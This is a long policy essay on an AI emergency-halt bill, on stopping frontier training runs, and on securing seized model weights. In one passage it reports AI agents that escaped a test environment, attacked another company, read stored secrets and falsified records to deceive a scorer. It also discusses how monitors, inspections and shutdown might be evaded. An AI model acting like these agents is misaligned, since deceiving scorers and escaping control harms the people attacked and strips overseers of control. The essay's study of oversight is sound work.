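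It is unclear whether the agents' conduct counts as hiding their actions. They falsified records to deceive a scorer, and a court would have to decide whether a scorer is a monitoring mechanism. METR found successful falsification in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated, all of it small-scale.

The testing exclusion is the hardest part. Sweezy (2026), in *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, reads it as not covering this incident, because the agents had left the controlled environment that the bill requires for red-teaming. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could concede that it had lost control of the environment and still claim the exclusion.

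The exclusion may not apply to what happened in May, when agents first reached the internet during training, because training is not obviously structured testing. The bill would probably still not cover this activity, since OpenAI did not offer those research models to anyone.

Timing would also have been a problem. A company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but the bill does not specify whose knowledge counts. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, which would have made a report due on 4 August, about three weeks after the main attack. If the company became aware when its internal team saw the first signs in late May, the report would have been due in mid-June, before the attack.

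The wording fits poorly because it was drafted before either company had disclosed the break-in. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, although the sponsors later cited the break-in as an example of the danger. They have time to fix the wording, but perhaps not much, because Lieu wants the bill passed before this Congress ends (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

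Whatever the bill's wording, the incident makes a stronger case for a halt than for custody. The models had found previously unknown flaws in real systems and used them against a real company. The agents also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, which is a good reason to ask how safe its model weights were. But OpenAI disclosed its role, encrypted the main model, restricted researchers' access to it and paused some training. An outside inspection of its security would have been a reasonable next step, followed by custody if the company failed it and could not fix the problems quickly.

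### The cost of each mistake

If officials halt a safe run, the developer mainly loses time and money. OpenAI says its pause after the break-in came at "significant cost and delays". Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, so a 45-day halt there would waste at most about $5 billion of capacity. The real figure would be lower, because training uses only some of the chips and the company could give them other work. The public would also wait longer for any benefits the model might bring.

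Taking custody of a safe model does more damage than halting its training, and returning the weights would not undo that damage, because by then rivals may have released better models and key staff may have left the developer.

If officials let a dangerous training run finish, they may never get another chance to contain the model. Barnett rates both developing and releasing a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He includes models that could help build a dangerous successor, though the risk from these models may be less obvious. He recommends acting early because governments might pass the point of no return without noticing.

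A simple rule captures the trade-off. Let $C$ be the cost of acting against a safe model and $L$ the loss that acting would prevent if the model is dangerous. Officials who want to keep the expected loss low should act when the probability of danger, $p$, satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}.$$

Suppose a dangerous model would cause $500 billion of damage. A halt that costs $5 billion makes sense if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 1%. Custody that destroys half the value of a $400 billion company makes sense only if that chance is above about 29%. In the earlier example, a flagged model had a 15% chance of being dangerous, which would justify a halt but not custody. If dangerous models recognise the test, a flagged model has only a 2% chance of being dangerous, but that would still justify a halt.

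The rule fails if the possible loss is unlimited, because officials would then have to stop any run on the faintest suspicion. It also treats each decision separately. In the example, officials would stop five or six safe runs for each dangerous one, and after a few false alarms, developers, courts and Congress might no longer believe them.

### What bank regulators did with their powers

The rule assumes that officials will act once the evidence is good enough. Bank regulators in the 1980s often did not, and the worst delays involved savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans. As interest rates rose and these lenders ran out of capital, their regulator lowered the capital requirement from 5% to 3%. According to an FDIC history of the crisis, paying off the insured depositors of the insolvent lenders at the end of 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but their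 insurance fund held only about $6 billion. Many insolvent lenders stayed open and made riskier loans. Curry and Shibut, two FDIC economists, later put the total cost of the crisis at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Delay explains only part of the increase, since property prices also collapsed and some lenders that were sound in 1983 failed later.

The 2008 crisis was the first severe test of prompt corrective action, which Congress had adopted after an earlier crisis to prevent another. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in 2011. More than 300 insured institutions had failed since 2007, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion. Every bank that went through the process because it lacked capital and then failed caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, these losses were similar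 to those from failed banks that had not gone through it.

The comparison does not prove the rule useless, because the two groups of banks may have differed in other ways and it leaves out banks that raised capital and survived. Regulators told the GAO that the process encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. But capital falls late in a bank's decline. The GAO found that other signs, such as bad loans and heavy lending to a single sector, gave earlier warning, and it recommended that regulators consider adding triggers.

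*When Time Is Not on Our Side* (Cole and White, 2017) examined 433 commercial banks that failed between 2007 and 2014 and found that delays in closing them may have cost as much as $18.5 billion, or 37% of the FDIC's estimated total loss on those banks. Regulators closed many of the banks too late even though a mandatory trigger had reduced their freedom to wait.

Regulators were even more reluctant to let the largest banks fail. Tarullo notes that in the 2008 crisis the government generally rescued them with arranged mergers, emergency loans and new capital. A frontier developer worth more than a trillion dollars, with thousands of business customers, would probably get similar treatment. An agency with no secure place to keep the weights would also have a reason to wait, as did the regulator that had too little money in its fund to close insolvent lenders.

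The June 2026 directive, by contrast, suggests that officials would act, since the Commerce Department moved within days and on disputed evidence. But the directive only suspended access to a product, so it is better evidence that officials will use a moderate power quickly than that they would use the most drastic one.

### Automatic triggers or judgement

A trigger written in advance makes it harder for officials to give in to lobbying or to hope that the problem will go away. Wasil and colleagues recommend that the government define red lines for AI that would trigger emergency plans. People who have the power to stop something often don't use it. Perez describes how, in February 2026, riders passed a man trapped at the bottom of a Massachusetts escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button.

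OpenAI's staff could have stopped the ExploitGym runs in June but let them continue. Under the company's new default, staff responding to the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also found that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but the system was not running on those tests.

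The first argument for discretion is that the measures are weak. A rule tied to capital alone would have missed SVB. An AI trigger would probably become outdated faster, because next year's models may recognise a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones this year. Developers would also learn to train up to just below the threshold. Tarullo adds that when agencies try to systematise supervision, they can discourage staff from using the judgement that makes supervision worthwhile.

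Given the harm a mistake could do in each case, it may make sense to trigger halts automatically and leave custody to officials' judgement. A severe test result or a confirmed escape could stop a run for a short fixed period unless officials explain in writing why it should continue. This would tolerate many false alarms because each would do fairly little harm. Custody would need a separate finding that the model is dangerous and that the developer either will not obey or cannot protect the weights. Officials could still hesitate over custody, but the run would already be stopped.

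### Deterrence and concealment

The threat of losing its model weights could push a developer to improve its security and stop risky runs early. The threat will have little effect if the developer thinks the government is unlikely to act, or would take weights from careful companies too.

The same threat gives developers a reason to hide evidence, most of which they produce and store themselves. METR's investigators worried about a milder version of this problem, that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to study serious incidents. They write that this affected their decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI's disclosure has already had legal consequences. The week it published its technical report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

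The Kill Switch Act gives companies some encouragement to be open. The Secretary would have to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine, and the non-public information companies submit would be exempt from public-records laws. Neither provision would protect a company from an emergency order, but the testing exclusion would. This is the best argument for the exclusion, because companies could look for frightening behaviour without risking a shutdown if they found it. However, the exclusion would also stop officials from acting on some of the earliest evidence they could get.

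A better arrangement would let a bad test result lead to an inspection and keep the harshest measures for companies that hide such a result. This would work only if officials had a fair chance of detecting concealment. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular government interviews with developers' employees and auditors stationed inside the companies. Banks face similar scrutiny from examiners who can see their internal records. The public learned of the break-in in July 2026 because the agents had attacked another company, which noticed and disclosed it. But if a model shows a dangerous ability during training and harms nobody outside the company, the developer's staff may be the only people who know.

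## How a training run is stopped and the stop checked

In the power-grid example, officials would want to serve the halt order on the developer and the data centre's operator at the same time. The developer's engineers can stop the run cleanly, and the operator can stop it if the engineers refuse. Assuming a law like the FRONTIER Act gave officials the authority, the order would still have to identify the run precisely, because a large developer runs many jobs at once and most of them are unrelated to the dangerous model.

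### From the order to the last running copy

Engineers would end the training job through the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. They would then make sure the job did not resume, because training software commonly restarts a stopped run automatically and related jobs may already be waiting in the queue. If the run spans several data centres, someone has to confirm the stop at each one.

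The engineers could let the job save a final checkpoint first, but little training would be lost if officials refused to wait. The K2-Horizon team saved checkpoints so often that an abrupt stop would have erased less than 0.06% of the model's pre-training.

Engineers would next suspend the logins that can start training jobs and the ones that can copy or delete checkpoints. They would also have to suspend the accounts that programs use, because a scheduled backup job like the K2-Horizon team's would keep copying checkpoints to the cloud after the halt unless somebody switched it off. Closing the developer's whole cloud account could lead the cloud company to delete files that investigators need.

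Ending the training job does not stop copies of the model that are already running. During reinforcement learning and testing, these copies may act as agents with access to other computers, as OpenAI's did in 2026. Perez warns that stopping such agents at one point may leave their activity running elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues think it fairly straightforward to shut down a system still confined to data centres. Officials might find the right machines by tracing the system's internet address. Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether a system that has spread to personal computers can be shut down at all. Their ideas for further research include cutting off parts of the electrical grid.

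The order must also specify what the developer may do with the last checkpoint. An unfinished model can be useful, so the developer might skip the rest of pre-training and start post-training, or have the model write code for its successor. A ban on all internal use would prevent this, but it would also keep safety researchers from studying the ability that alarmed officials. The order could make an exception for named testers working on isolated machines.

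### What remains on the disks

A checkpoint can hold the weights alone or everything the run needs to continue exactly where it stopped. Take a model with a trillion parameters, which is another word for weights. At the usual two bytes each, the weights fill 2 terabytes. A common training method also keeps a more precise four-byte copy of every weight and two four-byte running averages that steer its next adjustment. A full checkpoint therefore takes up

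$$10^{12} \times (2 + 4 + 4 + 4)\ \text{bytes} = 14\ \text{terabytes}.$$

The total storage needed depends on how many checkpoints the developer keeps. Full checkpoints of the trillion-parameter model would fill 1,260 terabytes if the developer kept 90, roughly as many as the K2-Horizon team kept from pre-training. They would fill about 25,000 terabytes if it kept 1,800, roughly as many as the team saved in all.

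Officials need to preserve only one good recent checkpoint to keep the halt reversible, since the developer can load it even months later. If every checkpoint is gone, the run has to restart from the beginning. Moving a collection of 90 full checkpoints to government machines would take nearly 12 days over a 10-gigabit line. Someone who wanted to resume the run in secret could copy the latest weights over the same line in 27 minutes.

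### The price of idle chips

Suppose the halted run used 100,000 chips and each costs $2 an hour, an assumed price. Leaving them idle costs

$$100{,}000 \times \$2 \times 24 = \$4.8\ \text{million a day}.$$

A 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would then cost $216 million in idle chips, and a 90-day final order another $432 million. The Act's maximum civil fine of $10 million a day is about twice the daily cost of the idle chips, so a developer weighing only those two amounts would obey. It might still disobey if it feared losing its lead to a rival.

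The developer could avoid most of this cost by using the chips for other work, such as answering customers' questions. But then inspectors could no longer confirm the halt by checking that the machines were off. They would have to find out what the chips were doing, which is much harder.

### Where to stop a run

| Point of control | How it stops the run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Engineers end the job and lock the files | Staff may refuse or restart the run elsewhere |
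| Cloud provider | The company cuts off the developer's access to chips | Little help if the developer owns its data centres |
| Data centre's power | The operator switches the machines off | Customers and other tenants lose service too |
| Chips | A built-in control blocks the job | Nobody has a working version |

It makes sense to start with the developer because its engineers know where everything is. Developers do stop runs when they are worried enough, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

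Cloud companies are the obvious backup, because they could refuse chips to a developer that had broken a rule. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares them to airlines, which must keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes deny boarding. However, some leading developers run their own data centres or have close partnerships with a single cloud company, which may have its own reasons to want the run to continue.

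Switching off the power stops any job, whatever the software does. The operator has to do it, because most data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the grid connection fails. If the same building also serves hospitals or other businesses, switching off the power interrupts their services too.

Barnett and colleagues graded these methods by how ready the technology was in 2025. Inspections and controls at the data centre got the top grade, meaning that no technical obstacle remained. Controls built into chips and monitoring by software got the lowest, meaning that not even a working prototype existed. Barnett and colleagues also think a developer might find software monitoring easier to subvert. The top grade is right for turning machines off, but too high for another data-centre method, working out from outside measurements what kind of job the chips are running, which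 is still an unsolved problem.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Pre-training a model and running it for customers produce different patterns of chip use and data traffic. In pre-training, thousands of chips work on the same step and constantly exchange the adjustments they calculate. When a model answers customers, small groups of chips handle separate requests and exchange little data with other groups. Customer traffic also tends to rise and fall over the day, while a training run keeps its chips busy around the clock.

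Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies could probably recognise a large training run, and estimate how much computing it had used, from billing records and basic hardware data that they mostly already have. The companies could not tell what data the model was learning from without seeing the customer's code. The paper calls it an unsolved problem that customers can disguise their work, as a developer defying a halt order would.

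Reinforcement learning is harder to detect than pre-training. The model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which uses the same kind of computation as answering customers, and the chips adjust the weights only in between. An outside observer could therefore mistake it for heavy customer traffic. This is a serious gap in monitoring because reinforcement learning can take up most of a run's chip time, as it did for Reflection's Beam model.

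### How inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states could check each other's AI projects without stealing each other's secrets. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared work is what the developer says it is, and that no chips are doing undeclared work. The paper describes six ways to do this, three using equipment and three relying on people.

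Inspectors can use power meters to help check whether chips declared idle are running. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips declares that 60,000 are serving customers and the rest are idle. If the building draws as much power as 80,000 busy chips would, inspectors should ask about the extra 20,000. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work on a small set of machines that both sides trust and compare the results, though a cheating developer would try to design fake work that passes this test.

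Inspectors could attach network taps to the cables between chips and check whether the data passing through fits the declared work. Alternatively, the chips could keep protected logs. Some chips already have security features that could help with this, but less secure ones might need replacing.

The other three methods are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. A secret run needs engineers to operate it, and any of them might report it or contradict a colleague in an interview. Governments could start using these methods quickly because none of them requires new technology. How well the methods work depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal those people are.

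There is little evidence that these methods would work. Baker and colleagues relied on published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis rather than a trial at a working data centre. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but expected that people could get around the equipment-based methods until engineers made substantial progress. Many of the devices did not exist yet, or no one had seriously tried to defeat them.

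The paper also concerns projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Beam's two main training stages took only about seven weeks, and a developer that defied a halt order near the end of a run might need much less time to finish it.

A government checking a company on its own territory has an easier job than a state checking a rival. It can send inspectors into the building, demand the scheduler's records and prosecute managers who lie. If it still doubts the results, it can have the chips powered off or disconnected and let inspectors confirm it, which Barnett calls a last resort. For now this is the only check that would convince a sceptic, and it costs the full $4.8 million a day in the example, plus whatever the lost service costs customers.

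### Anthropic's six-week delay

Even a halt that everyone obeys may not slow AI progress much. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on more capable models. Its existing models stayed available.

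Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

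The group's model treats progress as the product of computing power and research into using it better. As AI systems improve, they do more of that research, which speeds up the next improvement. The forecasters estimate the effect of a delay by comparing how soon simulated AI systems reach a given ability with and without the delay. The forecast depends on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

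The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research. When pre-training starts in January, it can use what the researchers learn in the meantime. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At a steady pace, a run that starts six weeks late needs 12% to 38% less computing power to reach the same level.

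Anthropic's other promise, which may matter more, is that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if this rule applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

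A two-week wait can do more than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model and slows how quickly each model helps build the next. Critics still find the wait far too short, and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near a cliff. For anyone drafting a halt order, though, the wait's advantage over the delay suggests that restricting internal use could matter more than stopping one training run.

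The estimate of two to three days measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment, and six weeks may be enough to make real improvements in how it guards its weights. A government halting one dangerous model would want time for much the same purpose, and the halt could succeed even if the industry barely slowed.

### If every developer had to stop

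When one company stops, its rivals can keep going. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not just companies' own decisions to slow down. Anthropic has similarly said that a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

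A company can also stop alone and wait to see whether others follow. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which the company resumes training if the others don't. The company could stop only its frontier training runs, or also the small experiments that lead to better methods.

The same choice would decide how much a halt on every developer achieved. If the halt covered only large pre-training runs, no rival could pull ahead by starting one, but all developers would keep finding better methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this unused progress an overhang. When the halt ends, or one company breaks it, progress could jump back towards where it would have been without the halt. They also think existing pre-trained models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce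 an AI that can automate AI research.

They would still welcome a limit on pre-training, because the benefit of the extra time probably outweighs the harm of faster progress afterwards. But they would prefer a limit that also covered research into better methods. Such research would be much harder to monitor than a training run, because people can run small experiments on few chips and develop ideas without any.

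Halting every American developer would not stop the Chinese ones, which Amodei estimates are rarely more than six to twelve months behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, resuming slowly if the talks failed. Such an agreement would depend on the methods that Baker and colleagues consider unfinished, because China could keep American inspectors out of its data centres.

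## Who would secure seized weights, and how

Once the run in the power-grid example has stopped, officials must decide where to keep the checkpoints, which organisation guards them and who can open them. All three decisions depend on who might try to steal the files.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual standard for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that drew on interviews with more than 30 experts. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to a military takeover of the building, and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

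| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a second login step |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
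| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside network connection; eight layers |

A model that can break into power grids would attract attackers from the last two rows. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the top security level, compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

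In 2024 RAND judged security level 5 impossible to reach at the time and expected developers to need help from the national security agencies. Some of its experts thought level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. The levels are therefore informed estimates, and meeting one does not guarantee that weights are safe.

Developers have improved their security since then. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cutting the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, and temporarily moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work. But the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI,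 Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*), citing two unnamed people (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, gave much the same assessment on the record. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that it could not yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers.

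Level 5 is still years away. The task force behind the draft standard wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on current trends, AI will probably start automating AI research before then.

### Is a government site any safer?

No US agency appears to have published a rating of its own sites on RAND's scale. Level 5 requires protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, along with many other measures, so a classified site would start closer to level 5 but would not automatically qualify. RAND cites breaches at US intelligence agencies as evidence that even organisations that invest heavily in security lose secrets.

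Ordinary government networks have a worse security record. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment records, disclosed that hackers had stolen personnel files on 4.2 million people and background-check records on 21.5 million. US officials linked the theft to China. The agency had spotted one intruder in March 2014 and expelled it that May, but another had entered earlier that month with a contractor's login and went unnoticed until April 2015. A Homeland Security official told Congress that encryption would not have helped, because the hackers had valid logins.

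Like a theft of weights, this theft left the originals in place, and nobody could take the copies back. The stolen files included 5.6 million people's fingerprints, which their owners can't change. But the agency needed its records online so that staff across the government could use them, whereas weights that nobody is running can be stored on a disconnected machine. A spy can also use a single stolen personnel file, while a thief needs nearly all of a model's weights to run it.

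### Three places to keep the files

Anyone with access to a disk can copy an encrypted file on it, but reading the file requires the key. Officials therefore need to track who can access the disk and who has the key under each custody arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Who can copy the files | When theft is most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal them at the developer's site | Key holders, and anyone with an older unencrypted copy | Technicians who maintain the disks | The first hours |
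| Move them to a government site | Key holders and any staff they admit | People who load, carry and unload the drives | The move, while copies exist at both ends |
| Give them to an independent custodian | Key holders, who need not include the custodian | The custodian's staff and contractors | The handover, then whenever outsiders get access |

Sealing the weights in place is quickest. Officials would disconnect the storage, replace the developer's logins, encrypt the checkpoints with a new key and post guards. However, they would need technicians from the developer or cloud company to show them where everything is. Barnett points out that a developer could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could, and that copies may have been taken elsewhere before monitoring began. Some copies may be on staff computers. According to *Security*, a talk published by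 the research group FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops.

Guards cannot stop someone from copying the weights over a network. If officials cannot disconnect the storage, they can cap outgoing traffic so tightly that sending the weights would take months. Thiergart and colleagues recommend a physical limit like this because it works even if other defences fail.

The same limit would stop officials from sending the weights to a government site over the network, so officials would have to carry them there on encrypted drives. The key should travel separately, so that someone who steals a drive could not read it. On arrival, officials would check that the copy is complete before dealing with the original. Until the original is dealt with, they would have two places to guard, and RAND warns that one poorly protected copy can undo otherwise excellent security.

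The government site also has to be ready before any weights are seized. The draft standard calls for windowless rooms with unbroken walls, shielding against stray radio signals, interlocking doors, and at least two fully vetted people present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues warn that nobody can add such features at short notice. Without a prepared site, officials might move the weights somewhere less secure than the developer's data centre.

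An independent custodian might be a non-profit laboratory, a court-appointed expert or an escrow company, which already holds software code for customers in case a supplier fails. Giving the weights to a custodian with no interest in using them would prevent a developer from secretly resuming training or an intelligence agency from secretly opening the files.

A private custodian cannot vet its staff as thoroughly as the government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be enough for level 5. Outside contractors are also a risk. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes an incident in April 2026 in which a contractor's access reportedly let an unauthorised group reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release programme began. The group reached a running model, which is less serious than getting its weights, but a custodian's contractors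 could have much more direct access to the weights.

### A key that takes three people to use

Under any of these arrangements, officials could encrypt the weights and divide the key among several people. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose five officials each get a share and any three can open the weights. Real keys are enormous numbers, but 42 will do as an example. A trusted device picks two random numbers, here 15 and 8, and calculates

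$$f(x) = 42 + 15x + 8x^2 \pmod{97},$$

where "mod 97" means dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. The first official gets $f(1)$, the second gets $f(2)$, and so on, which gives the following shares:

| Official | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 65 | 7 | 62 | 36 | 26 |

Three points are enough to fix a curve of this type, so any three officials can work out the key, which is the curve's value at zero. Officials 1, 2 and 3 would calculate

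$$3 \times 65 - 3 \times 7 + 62 = 236,$$

which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97. Other groups of three use different multipliers and get the same answer. Officials 1 and 2 alone cannot narrow the key down at all. The missing share could be any number from 0 to 96, and each possibility gives a different key.

The key can be split among five officials so that any three shares open the weights. If each official independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single key holder. The officials can lose two shares and still open the weights, but if they lose three, nobody can open the weights without a spare key. RAND's security level 5 rules out such back-up access because a thief could use it too.

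The 0.1% figure assumes the officials are independent. If all five work for the same cabinet secretary, a single order might produce three shares. It would be safer to spread the shares among, for example, the agency holding the files, a court, a congressional appointee, an outside laboratory and the developer. With one share, the developer could help open the weights but couldn't open them alone.

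Dividing the key does nothing about copies made before the weights were encrypted. It also does not protect the weights once three officials have opened them, because whoever controls the machine may be able to copy the weights or keep the reassembled key. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips do not claim to protect against physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends developing hardware that would guard the weights even in highly sensitive national security settings. Until such hardware exists, officials should open the weights rarely and only on isolated machines.

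Officials should also protect the encrypted file from theft, since a thief could keep it until someone breaks the encryption. This is a realistic concern because OpenAI and Anthropic have both developed software that can break certain encryption standards, according to Mehta.

Finally, a key cannot secure the developer's know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass on parts of it in a short conversation.

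### The Marshals Service and seized cryptocurrency

The US Marshals Service looks after property that federal agents seize, including cryptocurrency. Bitcoin resembles model weights in that anyone who has seen a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can copy it and use it to spend the coins.

Government custody of digital assets can fail when an insider keeps access to them. Shaun Bridges, a Secret Service agent, stole bitcoin while investigating the Silk Road drug market. In 2015, while awaiting sentencing for that theft, he used a private key he still had to take about 1,600 more bitcoin from a government wallet. They were worth about $359,000 at the time and $11.3 million by his second sentencing in 2017. Prosecutors had urged the Secret Service to move the bitcoin, but it had not done so.

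The Marshals have also had problems managing seized cryptocurrency. In 2022 the Justice Department's inspector general found that they were tracking some of it on spreadsheets without documented procedures. In January 2026 the blockchain investigator ZachXBT alleged that a relative of an executive at one of their contractors had stolen more than $40 million in seized coins.

The Secret Service could have made Bridges's key useless by moving the coins to a new wallet. Officials can't do the same for weights, because encrypting their own copy doesn't affect a copy that an employee took home. A public ledger also records every bitcoin transfer, so investigators can see when coins leave, whereas copying weights may leave no trace. The Marshals are well suited to serving the seizure order and guarding the building, but they would need another agency to protect the files.

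### The Energy Department and nuclear material

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the closest US precedent for government custody of a dangerous technology. It gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material in the country, with compensation for any previous owners. It also restricted information about nuclear weapons and about how to produce fissionable material. Universities and companies ran many of the commission's laboratories and plants under contract, as they do today for the Energy Department, which inherited the facilities. Congress allowed private ownership of fissionable material again in 1964.

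As far as anyone knows, no one has stolen a nuclear weapon from the U.S. government, but its custody of nuclear material has had serious lapses. In 1965 inspectors could not account for roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at a privately run plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, and investigators never settled what had happened to all of it. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the wall of the building that stored its uranium.

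Uranium is much easier to keep track of than model weights, because stealing it reduces the stockpile and detectors at the gate may pick up its radiation. The US government had also produced nearly all the country's fissionable material, so the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took little away from private companies. Frontier models, by contrast, start out in private hands, with copies in several places.

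A closer comparison is the disappearance in 2000 of two hard drives of nuclear weapons data from a vault at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory. They turned up weeks later behind a photocopier. Investigators found no evidence of spying, but getting a drive back does not prove that nobody copied it.

The Energy Department's laboratories look like the best custodians. They have armed guards, cleared staff, classified networks and computers large enough to run a frontier model. They have also worked with developers. In January 2025, OpenAI announced plans to install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. But the laboratories might want to use a seized model for their own research, which is one reason to give most shares of the decryption key to people outside the department.

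### The NSA and CAISI

The National Security Agency (NSA) probably knows more than any other candidate about how state hackers work, and RAND's level 4 requires a security team with that kind of experience. But the agency has lost dangerous files before. Harold Martin, a contractor who worked there and at other agencies, took home about 50 terabytes of data over two decades, 25 times the size of the weights in the trillion-parameter example. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the NSA's hacking tools. Other hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries by RAND's count.

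The NSA would also have a strong motive to open the weights. The Cairo Review cites reports that the agency was already using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A model that can break into power grids would be very useful for such work. The NSA could design the vault and test its defences without holding the files or enough key shares to open them.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, by contrast, knows the developers and their models, but its job is to evaluate models, and it has no public record of guarding weights against foreign spies. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recommends that any regulator establish its own information and personnel security. That takes time, so for now CAISI's testers could work at the vault and take only their results back to their offices.

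The safest workable plan would probably be to encrypt the weights at the developer's site on the first day, then carry one copy to an Energy Department site prepared in advance. But the weights are most exposed before and during the seizure, when they depend on the developer's security. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Washington must treat that security as a national responsibility. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the developers should "be required to do a lot more". Stronger security at the developers would help even if the government never seized a model, and it might remove one of the main reasons for seizing one.

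## Who would run the models and the company

The power-grid model can stay locked in a vault without anyone running it. But the developer also sells older models that officials have no reason to fear, and customers would notice within minutes if those stopped working. Someone has to keep that service running, and someone has to decide whether anyone may ever run the seized model. Studying a seized model might take one server and a small team, while running a commercial service takes much of a company.

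### What a government can command

| What the service needs | What officials can command | Who can walk away |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | The code and documents they leave behind | The engineers, with everything they know |
| Safety staff | The tests and filters they have built | The people who can repair a filter when users find a way round it |
| Chips | Machines the developer owns, and perhaps other capacity through priority defence orders | Foreign makers of replacements |
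| Cloud contracts | The developer's side of each contract | The cloud company, when a contract ends or the bills go unpaid |
| Software | The developer's own code | Outside companies that license the rest |
| Cash | Money in the developer's accounts | Lenders, investors and customers |

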